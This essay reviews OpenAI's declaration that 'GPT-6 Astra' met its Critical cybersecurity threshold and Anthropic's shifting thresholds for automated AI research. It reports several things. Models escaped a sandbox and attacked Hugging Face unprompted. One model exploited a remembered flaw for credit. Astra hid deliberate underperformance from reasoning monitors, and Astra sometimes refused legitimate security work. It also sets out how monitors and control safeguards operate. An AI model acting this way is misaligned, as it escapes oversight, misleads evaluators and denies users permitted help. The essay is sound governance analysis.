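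Twenty-five days later, OpenAI changed its assessment for the Critical threshold from "cannot rule out" to "meets". OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reported that further tests had settled the question and that the safeguards were now good enough for release. On 3 September OpenAI began giving Astra to a limited set of organisations. Willison (2026), a software developer who writes about new models, quoted OpenAI's plan to extend access to paying ChatGPT users and outside developers "over the coming days".

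OpenAI's wording on biology also became firmer, without better test scores to justify it, but for Astra's cyber abilities the company had new evidence.

### The benchmarks

Most of the evidence is in OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026). Some of the scores below come from noze's *GPT-6 Astra*, a review that compiled them.

| Test | Task | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench | Turn 41 known flaws in a browser component into attacks | – | 100% |
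| ExploitBench, refreshed | The same for 20 flaws disclosed in June to August 2026 | 11.5% | 39.0% |
| ExploitGym | Turn 869 known flaws in various software into complete attacks | 30.3% | 42.4% |
| SEC-Bench Pro | Find 183 flaws in two browser components | 79.1% | 85.4% |
| SRE-Bench | Work out how 262 programs function without their source code, in up to four attempts | 68.7% | 99.2% |
| Sandbox Bench | Break 22 pieces of software like those in OpenAI's own systems | 1 of 22 | 10 of 22 |
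| FrontierCyber (Irregular) | Attack real software and hardware | 34 of 226 | 86 of 226 |
| CyScenarioBench (Irregular) | Carry out long, multi-stage attacks | 6 of 10 | 9 of 10 |

ExploitBench is a public benchmark that tests how well models can build attacks on flaws in V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs code from websites. For each flaw, the model receives a description, the vulnerable code and the official fix. Astra got full marks even at its lowest level of reasoning effort, so the benchmark is saturated.

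The score is probably contaminated too, because the model may have read about these historical flaws in training. In one task, Astra failed to exploit the flaw it had been given, then recalled a different one from a later year, exploited that instead, and got full credit. The score still reflects some skill, since turning a remembered flaw into a working attack is hard, but it doesn't show what Astra can do with software whose flaws nobody has written about.

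OpenAI therefore built the refreshed version from 20 high-severity V8 flaws that became public after Astra's training data ended. Astra scored 39 percent. The drop from 100 partly reflects a difference in scoring, not just contamination. The original test credits partial progress and the best of five attempts, while the refreshed one measures how often the model gets its own code to run. The comparison with Sol is more useful. Astra scored more than three times as high as Sol and used far less text. During the test, Astra also discovered two previously unreported flaws and used them in its attacks.

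Sandbox Bench tests whether a model can break software that resembles the first layer of containment OpenAI uses around its own models. All but one of the flaws in the benchmark were unknown to the software's makers. Astra broke four of the five programs that run untrusted code, five of the fourteen that read files, and one of the three that control access to the internet. OpenAI says its security does not depend on this layer, because stronger ones surround it.

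OpenAI published cut-offs for its biology tests but none for these cyber tests, even though it used them in its most consequential threshold decision to date. Readers therefore can't tell whether a score of 30 percent on the refreshed test would have led to the same conclusion.

### The browser and the operating system

Two trials on real software gave much better evidence than the benchmarks. In each, OpenAI's experts asked Astra to find and exploit unknown flaws in a widely used, hardened product. Astra had the product's source code, ordinary research tools, web access and up to 64 copies of itself as assistants. The experts supervised for safety and checked the results, but OpenAI barred them from offering ideas or steering the research. Normally, a human researcher would point an AI agent at a promising part of the software and stop it from following dead ends.

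The first target was a browser. After 29 hours, Astra had linked several new flaws into an attack that escaped the browser's sandbox, the barrier that isolates web pages from the rest of the computer. Opening a single web file triggered the attack. The experts then realised that this copy of the browser lacked some of the protections in the official release, so they asked Astra to adapt the attack to that version, which took another 12 hours.

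The other target was an operating system's kernel, the core program that controls everything else on the machine. Within 12 hours, Astra found several new flaws and used them to give an ordinary user account full control. An attacker would still need another way to get that account first. OpenAI has withheld the names of both products while their makers fix the flaws.

Irregular's results for Astra were more mixed. Astra solved 86 of FrontierCyber's 226 challenges, two and a half times as many as Sol. Its successful attacks used new flaws in browsers, mobile phones and cloud databases, including one that let a person without an account read and change any data in a widely used database system. But Irregular saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target, and Astra solved none of the seven challenges in Elite, the hardest category.

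The models improved quickly on Irregular's long scenarios. GPT-5.3-Codex solved none of them in February, but Sol later solved six of ten and Astra solved nine. Their ability to evade detection seems to have barely changed. Astra succeeded on average 52 percent of the time on Irregular's smaller evasion challenges, compared with 53 percent for GPT-5.3-Codex seven months earlier, although the two sets of challenges may have differed. A model that is very good at finding flaws but sets off alarms half the time is more dangerous to a poorly monitored organisation than to a well-defended one.

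### Whether Astra met the definition

OpenAI didn't say which of the two routes qualified Astra as Critical. Its summary in *Path to Astra* follows the first route but uses looser wording. It replaces "hardened real-world critical systems" with "well-protected systems" and "without human intervention" with "without a person guiding each step", and it omits "all severity levels".

The original wording is harder to satisfy. Astra clearly developed functional zero-day exploits, and a full browser escape is about as severe as such attacks get. It also worked with very little human intervention. It did receive a second instruction, to switch to the official browser, but that instruction contained no expert guidance.

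The evidence for "many" is weaker. OpenAI described successful attacks on two hardened products. Irregular's 86 successes add much variety, but Irregular says none involved a fully hardened target. The two findings seem to conflict, since the public version of a major browser is hardened by any ordinary standard. Irregular may use a stricter definition of "fully hardened", or it may have given the model less time than the 41 hours the browser attack took. OpenAI doesn't explain Irregular's definition or say how much time the model had in Irregular's tests.

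Browsers and operating systems are "critical systems" if the phrase means software that almost everything else runs on. However, OpenAI's scenarios for catastrophe include disruption of industrial control systems and an intrusion into international finance that causes billions of dollars in losses, and OpenAI reported no tests against either kind of target.

There is less evidence for the second route. Astra received only a goal in the laboratory trials, and it did well on Irregular's long scenarios. But an attack on a real organisation would also involve getting in, staying hidden and reaching something valuable, and OpenAI reported no such attack against a hardened target.

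The published evidence falls short of the definition on the strictest reading, but on an ordinary reading it is good evidence for every part of it except "many". It amply justified a precautionary designation, and OpenAI went further than it had to by declaring the threshold met. A company that wanted to avoid a Critical designation could have cited Irregular's zero out of seven and kept Astra at High. OpenAI chose Critical even though that designation was supposed to be very burdensome.

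### "Halt further development"

OpenAI promised to "halt further development" of a Critical model until it had "specified safeguards and security controls standards that would meet a Critical standard". This promise was supposed to make reaching the Critical threshold burdensome. Taken literally, the promise only requires OpenAI to write the standard down, but a separate passage requires safeguards that sufficiently minimise the risk during development.

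On 7 August, OpenAI paused the internal work on Astra that did not yet meet its stricter security controls, and the rest continued. Axios reported that OpenAI would "slow down" development as the framework required, but the framework uses the word "halt".

OpenAI could argue that on 7 August it knew only that it could not rule out Critical, and that it had new controls in place by the time it declared the threshold met on 1 September. But this reading would make the halt almost meaningless, because a company could avoid ever halting by delaying the formal finding until its safeguards were ready.

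OpenAI was already slowing down for another reason, which makes this episode harder to interpret. Earlier that summer, during internal hacking tests with reduced safeguards, OpenAI models other than Astra had broken out of their isolated environment. They compromised parts of OpenAI's research infrastructure and then the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Nobody had told them to attack Hugging Face, according to OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II*.

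OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (18 August 2026) and *Path to Astra* let readers separate most of the steps by cause.

| Step | Cause | What followed |
|---|---|---|
| Stopped running frontier models in research clusters where they could execute code or use tools with internet access | Hugging Face incident | OpenAI restored the work one workload at a time |
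| Paused reinforcement learning, a late stage of training, for its latest models, including some of Astra's | Hugging Face incident | Resumed after two weeks, at first on a smaller scale |
| Held back larger training runs for future versions of Astra | Both | Restarted a large run on 28 August; still holding some smaller experiments on 1 September |
| Paused Astra work that did not meet stricter security controls | Critical not ruled out | Many workloads still paused on 18 August |
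| Monitored all use of Astra with tools, beyond training and testing | Critical not ruled out | Continued after release |
| Delayed the release and restricted advanced hacking abilities | Critical not ruled out, then met | Released on 3 September |

The two-week pause, the longest stop to training that OpenAI attributed to a single cause, was a response to the incident, not to a model crossing the threshold. OpenAI had not designated the models that attacked Hugging Face as Critical, the level at which its framework would have required a halt, so a real intrusion into another company's systems happened below that level. The framework's description of High had already covered this danger, stating that a model able to get past sandboxing and monitoring could compromise OpenAI's ability to track every other risk.

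OpenAI restarted the large run on 28 August, four days before it declared Astra Critical. It did not announce a new stop to frontier training after the declaration.

In April 2025 OpenAI also said in the framework that it expected to update the document before any of its models reached Critical, but it did not. According to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026), the company was still rewriting the framework on 18 August. Two weeks later it judged Astra against the old definitions. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, a separate document written to comply with Californian and European law, repeats the Critical wording as "Tier 3". Its mitigation rules have no equivalent of the halt clause and allow development to continue if OpenAI finds the remaining risk acceptable.

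### What the threshold did change

The designation still had substantial effects. OpenAI encrypted Astra's saved copies and restricted access to them. It required the model to pass tests for misalignment before staff could use it, then limited its internal use for an initial period. Automated monitors watch Astra's reasoning and actions whenever it uses tools. If they detect a likely breach of a critical security boundary, they page staff, who are expected to pause the work unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. OpenAI, which is short of chips, estimates that monitoring adds roughly 20 percent to the computing cost of the work it covers.

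The main change for the public was that Astra refused more requests. In tests designed to trick it into hacking, it refused 91.5 percent of harmful requests, compared with 59 percent for Sol. eWeek's *GPT-6 Astra* reported that the standard version also refuses some legitimate security work, including writing a demonstration of how a flaw could be exploited. OpenAI at first offered the full abilities only to a small group of testers, and planned to give defenders wider access later through a programme called Daybreak Blue.

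OpenAI also tested whether Astra would repeat the behaviour behind the Hugging Face incident. It took the hardest tasks from ExploitGym, the test the models had been running during the incident, and surrounded them with decoy systems that a model could attack as a shortcut. Sol, running without its production safeguards, went after the decoys in 56 percent of tests, while Astra did so in none.

Astra is much better than Sol at controlling what it reveals in its written reasoning, which somewhat weakens the new safeguards because some of the monitors read that reasoning. When OpenAI told both models to underperform on a test of dangerous knowledge and to hide it, a monitor reading only the reasoning caught Sol nearly every time and Astra less than 11 percent of the time. OpenAI found Astra less likely than Sol to break safety rules on its own, but concluded that it would probably be unable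 to reliably catch a model that chose to underperform in secret. That would make a future finding that a model is below a threshold much harder to trust, though it would not cast doubt on the finding that Astra is Critical, because a model can't fake a working browser attack.

### Objections and replies

As soon as OpenAI published the framework, critics noted that it had not yet specified its responses to Critical thresholds. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a commentary, made this point in April 2025. Sixteen months later, OpenAI had the test results but was still defining its security requirements. It had given the public eight weeks' warning that a model might reach High, but no comparable warning for Critical.

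Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, objected to the assumption that ordinary layered defences would be enough for High and probably even for Critical. He correctly predicted OpenAI's approach. Astra's safeguards are better versions of the refusals, monitors and access controls that Sol already had, with more emphasis on the model's own misbehaviour. He also summarises Critical, on the framework's older scale, as "do not train further". OpenAI did train further, and its case for doing so depends on the layers now reducing the risk enough. The refusal rate alone doesn't establish that, because an attacker can try many times, though an attack would also have to get past the other layers.

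OpenAI replies that it did slow down, at "great cost" to its research. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reported that its chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote that the company had always said it would act if capabilities were "outstripping the pace of safety and alignment". OpenAI also denied that the new measures were only a reaction to the Hugging Face incident, saying they were part of a general tightening of standards as its models improve. The timing of the two-week pause suggests that the incident mattered a great deal, but the extra steps of 7 August match the threshold decision.

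The opposite objection is that OpenAI should not have slowed down at all. When Anthropic dropped its commitment to pause in February, it argued that the world could end up less safe if one developer stopped while less careful ones went ahead. In August, Anthropic, which has no capability threshold for cyberattacks, said that its most capable models did not need a pause if it followed the safeguards in its latest risk report. The February argument has some merit against a long unilateral stop, but much less against a four-week delay, after which OpenAI's model was still ahead of its rivals on several hacking tests.

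A clause in OpenAI's framework allows the company to lower its safeguards if a competitor releases a Critical model without comparable ones, provided that OpenAI says so publicly, does not meaningfully increase the overall risk and stays more protective than the competitor. When OpenAI explained Astra's release, it pointed to the strength of its safeguards and did not cite this clause.

GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol have since reached Critical too, and the April 2025 framework has no level above it. Unless the promised revision adds one, a later model could be far better than Astra at breaking into hardened systems without crossing another cyber threshold.

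## Anthropic's threshold for automated AI research

Anthropic's threshold for automated AI research is meant to warn that AI systems are doing so much of the work of building their successors that progress could become too fast for people to oversee. OpenAI could declare its cybersecurity threshold met after watching Astra break into a hardened browser, but no such demonstration exists for Anthropic's threshold. Anthropic has rewritten the threshold five times since 2023. In doing so, it replaced a score on a list of tasks with a judgement about the speed of AI progress, and turned most of the duties that crossing the threshold would have triggered into recommendations.

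### From self-replication to a checkpoint

Anthropic's 2023 policy had no threshold for AI research. The closest threshold was for autonomous replication, where a model that succeeded on half of a set list of tasks would have triggered the stricter ASL-3 safeguards.

In October 2024, Anthropic reduced this threshold to a "checkpoint" in version 2.0 of the policy. Reaching it would now trigger further tests and faster work on safeguards, but not the safeguards themselves. Anthropic explained that it had originally wanted some threshold in place while it learned more about the threats, but no longer believed that these abilities, at the levels it first considered, called for ASL-3. That may well be right, since a model can do several hours of computer work unaided and still be unable to earn money, rent servers and evade people trying to shut it down. But Anthropic cites no test result in its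 log of changes to support this view.

In version 2.0, Anthropic also stopped naming the tests in advance. It argued that fixed tests could miss new risks or trigger at capabilities far below the dangerous level, and that its best tests changed too often for the board to approve each one. Instead, the company had to make a case that each model was far enough below every threshold. It also dropped the sixfold safety buffer, because the science of evaluation was not yet good enough to predict with confidence how large a buffer should be.

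Anthropic had already not fully followed some of the rules it was replacing. It admitted that it had not designed its tests in one field to establish the buffer, and had relied on observation and rough predictions instead. It had also replaced the autonomy tasks listed in the policy with others it considered better, and had run some tests without basic elicitation, such as prompting the model to reason step by step.

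Anthropic could not deliver the precision it had promised in the old rules, so dropping them made the policy more honest. The new rule also put the burden of proof on the company. But outsiders could not check whether Anthropic's case was good enough, whereas they could have checked whether a model passed half of a published list. *Anthropic rewrote its RSP*, a commentary on the revision, notes that the company also dropped the 2023 policy's call for "containment", which covers a model copying itself out of the company's systems as well as people stealing it. The new policy covered only security against theft, although the commentary adds that the old requirement had meant little at ASL-3.

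### Two levels in March 2025

Version 2.0 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy added a threshold for models that could significantly advance AI development. Five months later, *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.1* (2025) split the threshold into two levels.

A model reached the lower level, AI R&D-4, if it could "fully automate the work of an entry-level, remote-only Researcher at Anthropic". Anthropic would then need ASL-3 security and a written case identifying the main risks from a model pursuing its own goals and explaining how the company had reduced them.

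The higher level, AI R&D-5, was a "dramatic acceleration" of AI progress. Anthropic estimated that between early 2018 and early 2024, the computing power used to train leading models grew by a factor of 4.2 a year, better algorithms contributed another factor of 2.8, and improvements after training contributed a factor of 3. Together, these increased effective compute about 35 times a year, or roughly 1,000 times over two years (35 × 35). A model would reach AI R&D-5 if Anthropic observed or projected that two-year increase in a single year. The company would then need at least ASL-4 security, strong enough to stop state-backed thieves.

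The number was less firm than it looks, because it depended on a factor of 3 that Anthropic called an informal estimate. If the true factor were 2, two years of progress would be about a 550-fold increase, and if it were 4, about 2,200-fold. The cut-off could therefore vary fourfold depending on a figure that nobody could easily settle. Still, the definition specified a quantity, a period and a baseline more fully than any later version has.

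Anthropic still used the checkpoint to rule out both levels. The checkpoint now covered a wide range of software engineering tasks that take an expert two to eight hours, and Anthropic assumed that a model unable to do these could not automate AI research either. Once models could do them, the company had to judge directly whether they had reached either level.

### Claude Opus 4.5, Claude Opus 4.6 and the staff surveys

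By the time Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.5 in November 2025, its automated tests of AI research were close to saturated. Claude Opus 4.6 saturated most of them in February 2026. The tests could no longer show that a model was less capable than an entry-level researcher, so Anthropic turned to asking its own staff.

According to the models' system cards, Anthropic surveyed 18 heavy users of its programming tool about Opus 4.5, and none believed that the model could fully automate an entry-level research job. For Opus 4.6, it asked 16 people whether the model could become a drop-in replacement for an entry-level researcher with three months of improvements to the surrounding software. None thought so, and Anthropic based its decision mainly on that answer.

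Sixteen people is a small sample. If one in six of Anthropic's staff had believed that the model could replace a junior researcher, a random group of 16 would still have included none of them about one time in twenty. The respondents also worked for the company whose model they were judging. But the wording of the question matters more than either problem. A model fails to "fully" replace a junior colleague if it cannot do one important thing, such as keeping track of a messy project for several weeks, even if it does most of the rest of the job.

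The same people reported large gains in their own work. *wunan's shortform*, a thread on the forum LessWrong, quotes a critic who pointed out that the median heavy user estimated a doubling of productivity and that the average was above threefold. The critic suspected that the estimates were inflated but thought they left very little evidence against an imminent acceleration of AI research. Another participant did not believe the estimates, citing METR's 2025 experiment in which experienced programmers thought AI had made them faster when it had slowed them down.

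On 10 February 2026, Anthropic stated that Opus 4.6 had not crossed the AI R&D-4 threshold, but that confidently ruling out the threshold was "becoming increasingly difficult" and required judgements "more subjective than we would like". It published a report on the risk that the model might sabotage the company's work, as it had promised to do for every model clearly stronger than Opus 4.5. That report did much of what Anthropic's policy would have required if the model had crossed the threshold, and the other requirement, ASL-3 security, had been in place since May 2025.

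METR (2026) reviewed the section on automated research in Anthropic's February 2026 risk report and found in May that the report did not adequately support its conclusion. METR thought the survey of how staff used the model provided little evidence about the overall risk, because of the sample size, the coarse questions and how Anthropic framed them. It also objected that the argument overlooked how much AI might speed up research before fully automating it. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* adds that the report relied heavily on evidence outsiders could not see, including internal tests and monitoring for signs of acceleration.

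### Three wordings in five months

Two weeks after the Opus 4.6 statement, Anthropic replaced the whole policy. The entry-level researcher disappeared from it.

| Version | Replacing researchers | Speeding up progress | Baseline |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.1 (March 2025) | One entry-level, remote-only researcher | Two years of progress in one | Average for early 2018 to early 2024 |
| 3.0 (February 2026) | No separate test | Two years of progress in one | 2018 to 2024 |
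| 3.1 (April 2026) | All research scientists and engineers, at no more than five times the cost | Double the rate, plausibly because of AI | The rate expected without significant help from AI |
| 3.4 (July 2026) | The same | The same | That rate, and also the fastest sustained rate seen without such help |

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) described the threshold as AI that can fully automate "or otherwise dramatically accelerate" the work of large, top-tier research teams. This covered fields such as energy, robotics and weapons as well as AI, but Anthropic planned to test only for AI research, which it considered easier to measure and able to speed up the other fields. Its working test was whether one year with the model's help could bring as much progress as two years did between 2018 and 2024.

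This could have meant doubling the speed at which AI systems improve, or doubling the productivity of the people who improve them. On the second reading, the median answer in the Opus 4.5 survey would already have met the threshold. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.1* (2026) adopted the first reading, which is much harder to satisfy. The company's website described this as a clarification that did not significantly change the policy, but the policy's own log listed "some substantive changes".

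Version 3.1 also added the condition about replacing researchers, which is far more demanding than AI R&D-4 was because the models must be able to replace Anthropic's entire research and engineering staff. The cost limit is generous by comparison, since an AI system that does the work of a $1 million-a-year researcher for $5 million would still count. But a company would rely on models for nearly all of its research long before it could dismiss everyone, so the condition about speed is likely to be met first.

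Version 3.4 raised the bar for speed in two ways. The bigger change was to the baseline. The other was that, for a doubling to count, the trend now has to seem "likely" to lead to still greater acceleration, whereas under version 3.1 it was enough that it "could".

Suppose AI has been improving by 10 points a year on some index. The easy ideas are running out, so progress would now fall to 5 points a year without AI tools, but with them it stays at 10. That is double the rate expected without AI, so it would have satisfied version 3.1's comparison. It doesn't satisfy version 3.4's, because 10 points a year is no faster than before and progress would have to reach 20.

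Anthropic made this change deliberately, after discussing this kind of case. It reasoned that if AI is only offsetting a slowdown from other causes, progress will most likely continue at the same steady pace. The threshold is meant to identify "the onset of dramatic recursive self-improvement", in which each generation of AI speeds up work on the next, and the company admitted that this had "proven difficult to operationalize". The new wording makes sense as a definition of runaway progress, but it is a poor measure of how much a company depends on its models, because half of the progress in the example comes from AI and does not count toward the threshold.

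### What doubling the rate involves

Anthropic illustrates the size of a doubling with a company that triples both its computing power and the efficiency of its algorithms in a year. These gains multiply, so effective compute grows 9-fold. At double the rate, the company would make two years of progress in one year, an 81-fold gain (9 × 9). An 18-fold gain would be only about 1.3 times the usual rate.

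AI researchers may find better algorithms, but they can't easily speed up the supply of chips or data centres. If computing power still triples in a year, algorithms would have to improve 27-fold for the combined gain to reach 81-fold, which is three years of algorithmic progress at the old pace.

A large rise in productivity therefore need not cross the threshold. If AI made every researcher four times as productive, and that produced four years of algorithmic progress in one, algorithms would improve 81-fold and the total gain would be 243-fold, well past the threshold. If research has diminishing returns and four times the effort only doubles the pace, algorithms would improve 9-fold and the total gain would be 27-fold, which is one and a half times the usual rate of progress. Nobody knows which assumption is closer to the truth.

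*Section 2: RSP Evaluations*, a third-party summary of the Claude Mythos Preview system card, reports that Anthropic found about a fourfold uplift in productivity but did not count it as a doubling of progress. Anthropic argued that productivity does not translate directly into progress, and that it could confidently attribute recent gains to advances made by people. Early claims of large gains from AI had also not held up when staff investigated them. The company acknowledged that its measurements reflected earlier models, because Mythos Preview was too new to have affected them. In outside tests by METR and Epoch AI, the model rediscovered four of the five key insights of an unpublished machine-learning project, compared with two for Opus 4.6, but it was a poor judge of which ideas were good. METR later described an uplift of more than twofold for Anthropic's researchers as "plausibl[e]"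 in the title of a note.

### Data that could show a doubling

Anthropic needs a measure of "AI aggregate capabilities" to apply the test, but the policy does not name one. The obvious candidate is the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into a single scale. In September 2026 Epoch AI found that the best score had been rising by about 14 points a year since September 2024, so doubling that rate would mean about 28 points a year.

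Claude Fable 5.2 set a record of 174 in November, five points above GPT-6 Astra, which had come out in September. At the old pace, a five-point gain would have taken about four months, but these releases were a little over two months apart. The pace between them was therefore about double the old one, but two models are too few to establish a trend. If Anthropic had released the same model two months later, the apparent acceleration would have disappeared.

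METR had much better data because the equivalent of two and a half full-time people worked for it at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October 2026. They interviewed about fifteen employees and studied internal figures on benchmarks, computing power, staff numbers and AI use. METR published its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) on 5 November. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the assessment's main conclusion was that Anthropic's models were probably improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. METR would not have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3.

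The estimate came mostly from Anthropic's version of the Epoch index. By that measure, progress since October 2025 was 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95 percent interval from 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9.

When METR included models from all developers, the figure fell to 1.4. The difference may arise because Anthropic's earlier models were better than their scores suggested, which would exaggerate the later rise, or because its models are less tuned to benchmarks than other companies' are. Version 2.1 of the policy measured the progress of "the world's most capable model", but version 3.4 refers only to "the pace of AI progress", without specifying whether that means progress at Anthropic or across the industry. The choice matters because 1.9 is nearly a doubling, while 1.4 is well short of one.

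The policy also requires that the doubling be plausibly due in large part to AI. According to *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026), METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain the acceleration. It guessed, with substantial uncertainty, that AI accounted for about 80 percent of the current acceleration, though other factors probably influenced the speed-up of late 2025.

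If other factors supplied a fifth of the extra speed, progress without AI would have run at roughly 1.2 times the old rate. The actual rate was 1.9 times the old rate, or roughly 1.6 times the rate without AI. Version 3.4 requires a doubling on both comparisons, so on METR's central figures Anthropic narrowly misses the first and clearly misses the second. At 2.8, the top of the interval, it would meet both. The threshold of 2 is therefore well within the error range of the best measurement so far, which was made by a team that spent eleven weeks inside the company.

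OpenAI's record of pretraining loss, published on 22 November, points to a much larger change. Pretraining loss measures how badly the company's base models predict text they have not seen, in this case OpenAI's own code. METR calculated that this loss had fallen about seven times faster since early 2026 than from 2022 through 2025. The usual scaling laws predict a slowdown, because each further reduction in loss takes a larger increase in computing power than the one before.

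A sevenfold acceleration is far more than a doubling, but the loss was measured only for one company's models on one kind of text. There is also no agreed way to convert a fall in loss into a gain in aggregate capabilities, and the figure does not separate AI's contribution from that of new hardware or good human ideas. Still, it makes METR's result for Anthropic harder to dismiss as a peculiarity of one benchmark. The estimated acceleration depends heavily on the choice of measure, since the available measures give factors of 1.4, 1.9 and 7 for overlapping periods.

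Confirming a doubling also takes time. METR needed about a year of data to narrow its interval to 1.5 to 2.8, which is still wide. If the pace of progress has doubled, two years' worth of progress at the old pace will have happened by the time a year of data confirms it. Anthropic can avoid the wait by acting on a forecast, since the policy counts a doubling that the company "observe[s] or expect[s]", but a forecast is easier to dispute than a measurement.

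### "Not yet by a factor of 2"

Anthropic judged that every model it tested in the summer of 2026 fell short of its own staff. In June, it put Claude Mythos 5 well below its human engineers and on the expected trend, and cited METR's outside testing as consistent with this. In July, it found that Claude Opus 5 was not close to replacing its researchers and had not crossed the threshold for acceleration due to AI. In September, it again described its newest model, Claude Mythos 5.1, as well below its staff.

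The August risk report contained the most important finding because it covered the speed of research across the company. The public version stated that AI was making this research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version was less definite. Anthropic's central estimate was just below 2. The company thought this estimate was more likely to be too high than too low, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated from the private report's figures that one of the company's leading indicators implied an acceleration of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

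In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from the company's models as of 15 July was low, but thought it "plausible that they had crossed their early warning threshold".

Under the strict default that had put Claude Opus 4 under ASL-3, this would probably have been enough to trigger the threshold, because a company that privately considers a crossing plausible cannot easily show that it is unlikely. Under version 3.4, however, Anthropic considers the threshold met if it "determine[s]" that one of the conditions holds, so doubt no longer triggers it. This change of default has probably mattered more than any change to the definition.

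Four days after METR published its assessment, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2, the same model with different safeguards. In *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), Anthropic wrote that the model had helped engineers complete software migrations that would otherwise have been infeasible. In the system card, it again concluded that the model had not crossed the threshold. In *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, Mowshowitz (2026) accepted the system card's conclusions on biological weapons and, tentatively, on misalignment, but strongly objected to its conclusion on automated AI research because METR had just estimated an acceleration of about 1.9 times, and possibly as much as 3.

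It is fair to object that METR's results don't show that Anthropic crossed the threshold, and the 1.4 result is as valid as the 1.9. But the results don't support a plain "no" either. Anthropic could have made a precautionary designation, as it did for biological weapons in 2025, and chose not to.

Outsiders can't settle the disagreement, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. The company wanted to withhold information that could help other developers speed up. METR could still publish its overall conclusions. It noted that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that both its own staff and Anthropic's were uncertain about them.

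### What a crossing would now require

Until February 2026, reaching AI R&D-5 would have required Anthropic to have at least ASL-4 security. *Anthropic's updated Responsible Scaling Policy*, which announced version 2.0, stressed the company's promise not to train or deploy models without adequate safeguards. Version 3.0 divided the safeguards into two columns, one for what Anthropic plans to do and one for what it recommends to the whole industry. Anthropic wrote that it "cannot commit to following [the recommendations] unilaterally."

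The strictest measures are now in the second column. At this threshold, a developer should be able to argue strongly that neither a team backed by a leading state nor malicious insiders, including the chief executive, could use or steal its models to cause a catastrophe. The developer should also show that its models have not acquired dangerous goals, allowing for the possibility that the models have tampered with the evidence.

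In its own column, Anthropic plans milder measures: ambitious research projects on security, complete logs of all important AI development work, regular assessments of its models' behaviour, and internal testers who find more jailbreaks than its public bounty programme does. These measures are worthwhile, but they don't depend on a model crossing the threshold. Anthropic had already launched the security projects by April 2026.

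Crossing this threshold can trigger two requirements. First, if a risk report covers a model past the threshold and Anthropic has removed information that outside researchers would need to judge the risk, Anthropic must give the full report to at least one independent reviewer and ask for public comments within 30 days. METR has already done a similar review of one section, by agreement. Second, if Anthropic has clear evidence that nobody else will soon have such a model, it must delay development until it can show that catastrophic risk is contained. If it has strong evidence that all its competitors with such models have good safeguards, it must match those safeguards, delaying development if necessary.

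Neither condition is likely to hold soon. Competitors are too close for Anthropic to be clearly alone, and it has no way to inspect all of their safeguards. Most probably, several companies will be near the threshold and some will be poorly protected, in which case the policy requires no delay. Anthropic may still pause, as version 3.1 made explicit, and in November 2026 it postponed its next large training run without declaring any threshold crossed. OpenAI's own threshold for AI self-improvement still requires a halt at the top level.

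### The threshold for misaligned systems

The entry-level researcher threshold was also meant to make Anthropic explain why its models would not work against the company. Version 3.0 moved this to a separate threshold, called "high-stakes sabotage opportunities" at first and "misaligned AI systems in high-stakes settings" in version 3.4.

The threshold applies to AI systems that people rely on heavily, that have extensive access to sensitive assets, and that have a moderate capacity to pursue goals on their own and hide what they are doing. Together, these conditions must make it "plausible" that the systems could carry out sabotage that permanently and substantially raises the odds of a later catastrophe. Anthropic expects the threshold to apply first inside AI companies, where a model might influence how its successors are trained or distort the evidence about their safety.

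Anthropic decides how much it relies on a model and how much access the model has, so it could cross this threshold by giving an existing model more permissions. No benchmark would detect that. However, "plausible" is a weak requirement, so the threshold can be reached well before anyone shows that a model would try to sabotage anything. It therefore applies to some cases that the acceleration test misses, including a company whose progress is steady but depends on AI.

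Crossing this threshold again mostly requires disclosure. Anthropic's risk reports, published every three to six months, must describe its models' abilities and tendencies, its monitoring and the overall risk. Anthropic recommends a stronger standard for the industry, a convincing argument that the systems will not commit such sabotage. It expects to meet that standard but does not guarantee that it will.

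### Arguments about version 3

Anthropic defends the change by arguing against stopping alone while less careful developers go ahead. Since October 2024, a footnote had already allowed it to lower its required safeguards if a competitor passed a threshold without equivalent protections, as long as it acknowledged the overall risk and pressed the US government to act. Version 3.0 made that exception the normal arrangement before any competitor had met the condition. Anthropic wrote that the situation had "not yet arisen" but looked likely enough to prepare for.

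*Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research institute GovAI, gives a qualified defence. It argues that a company does better to be honest about its constraints than to keep commitments it would not follow. It praises the new risk reports for their transparency but notes that they still rely largely on what the company chooses to report. It also warns that other developers may use Anthropic's example as an excuse to weaken their own commitments without adding anything to compensate.

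The case for honesty is strong where a promise was impossible to keep. Security that can stop a determined state may have been such a promise, since no company is known to have achieved it. The case is weaker for the threshold itself. Competition did not prevent Anthropic from keeping the rule that uncertain cases count as crossings, or from publishing "roughly two" in August. Both would have added little burden, because a crossing now triggers so few duties.

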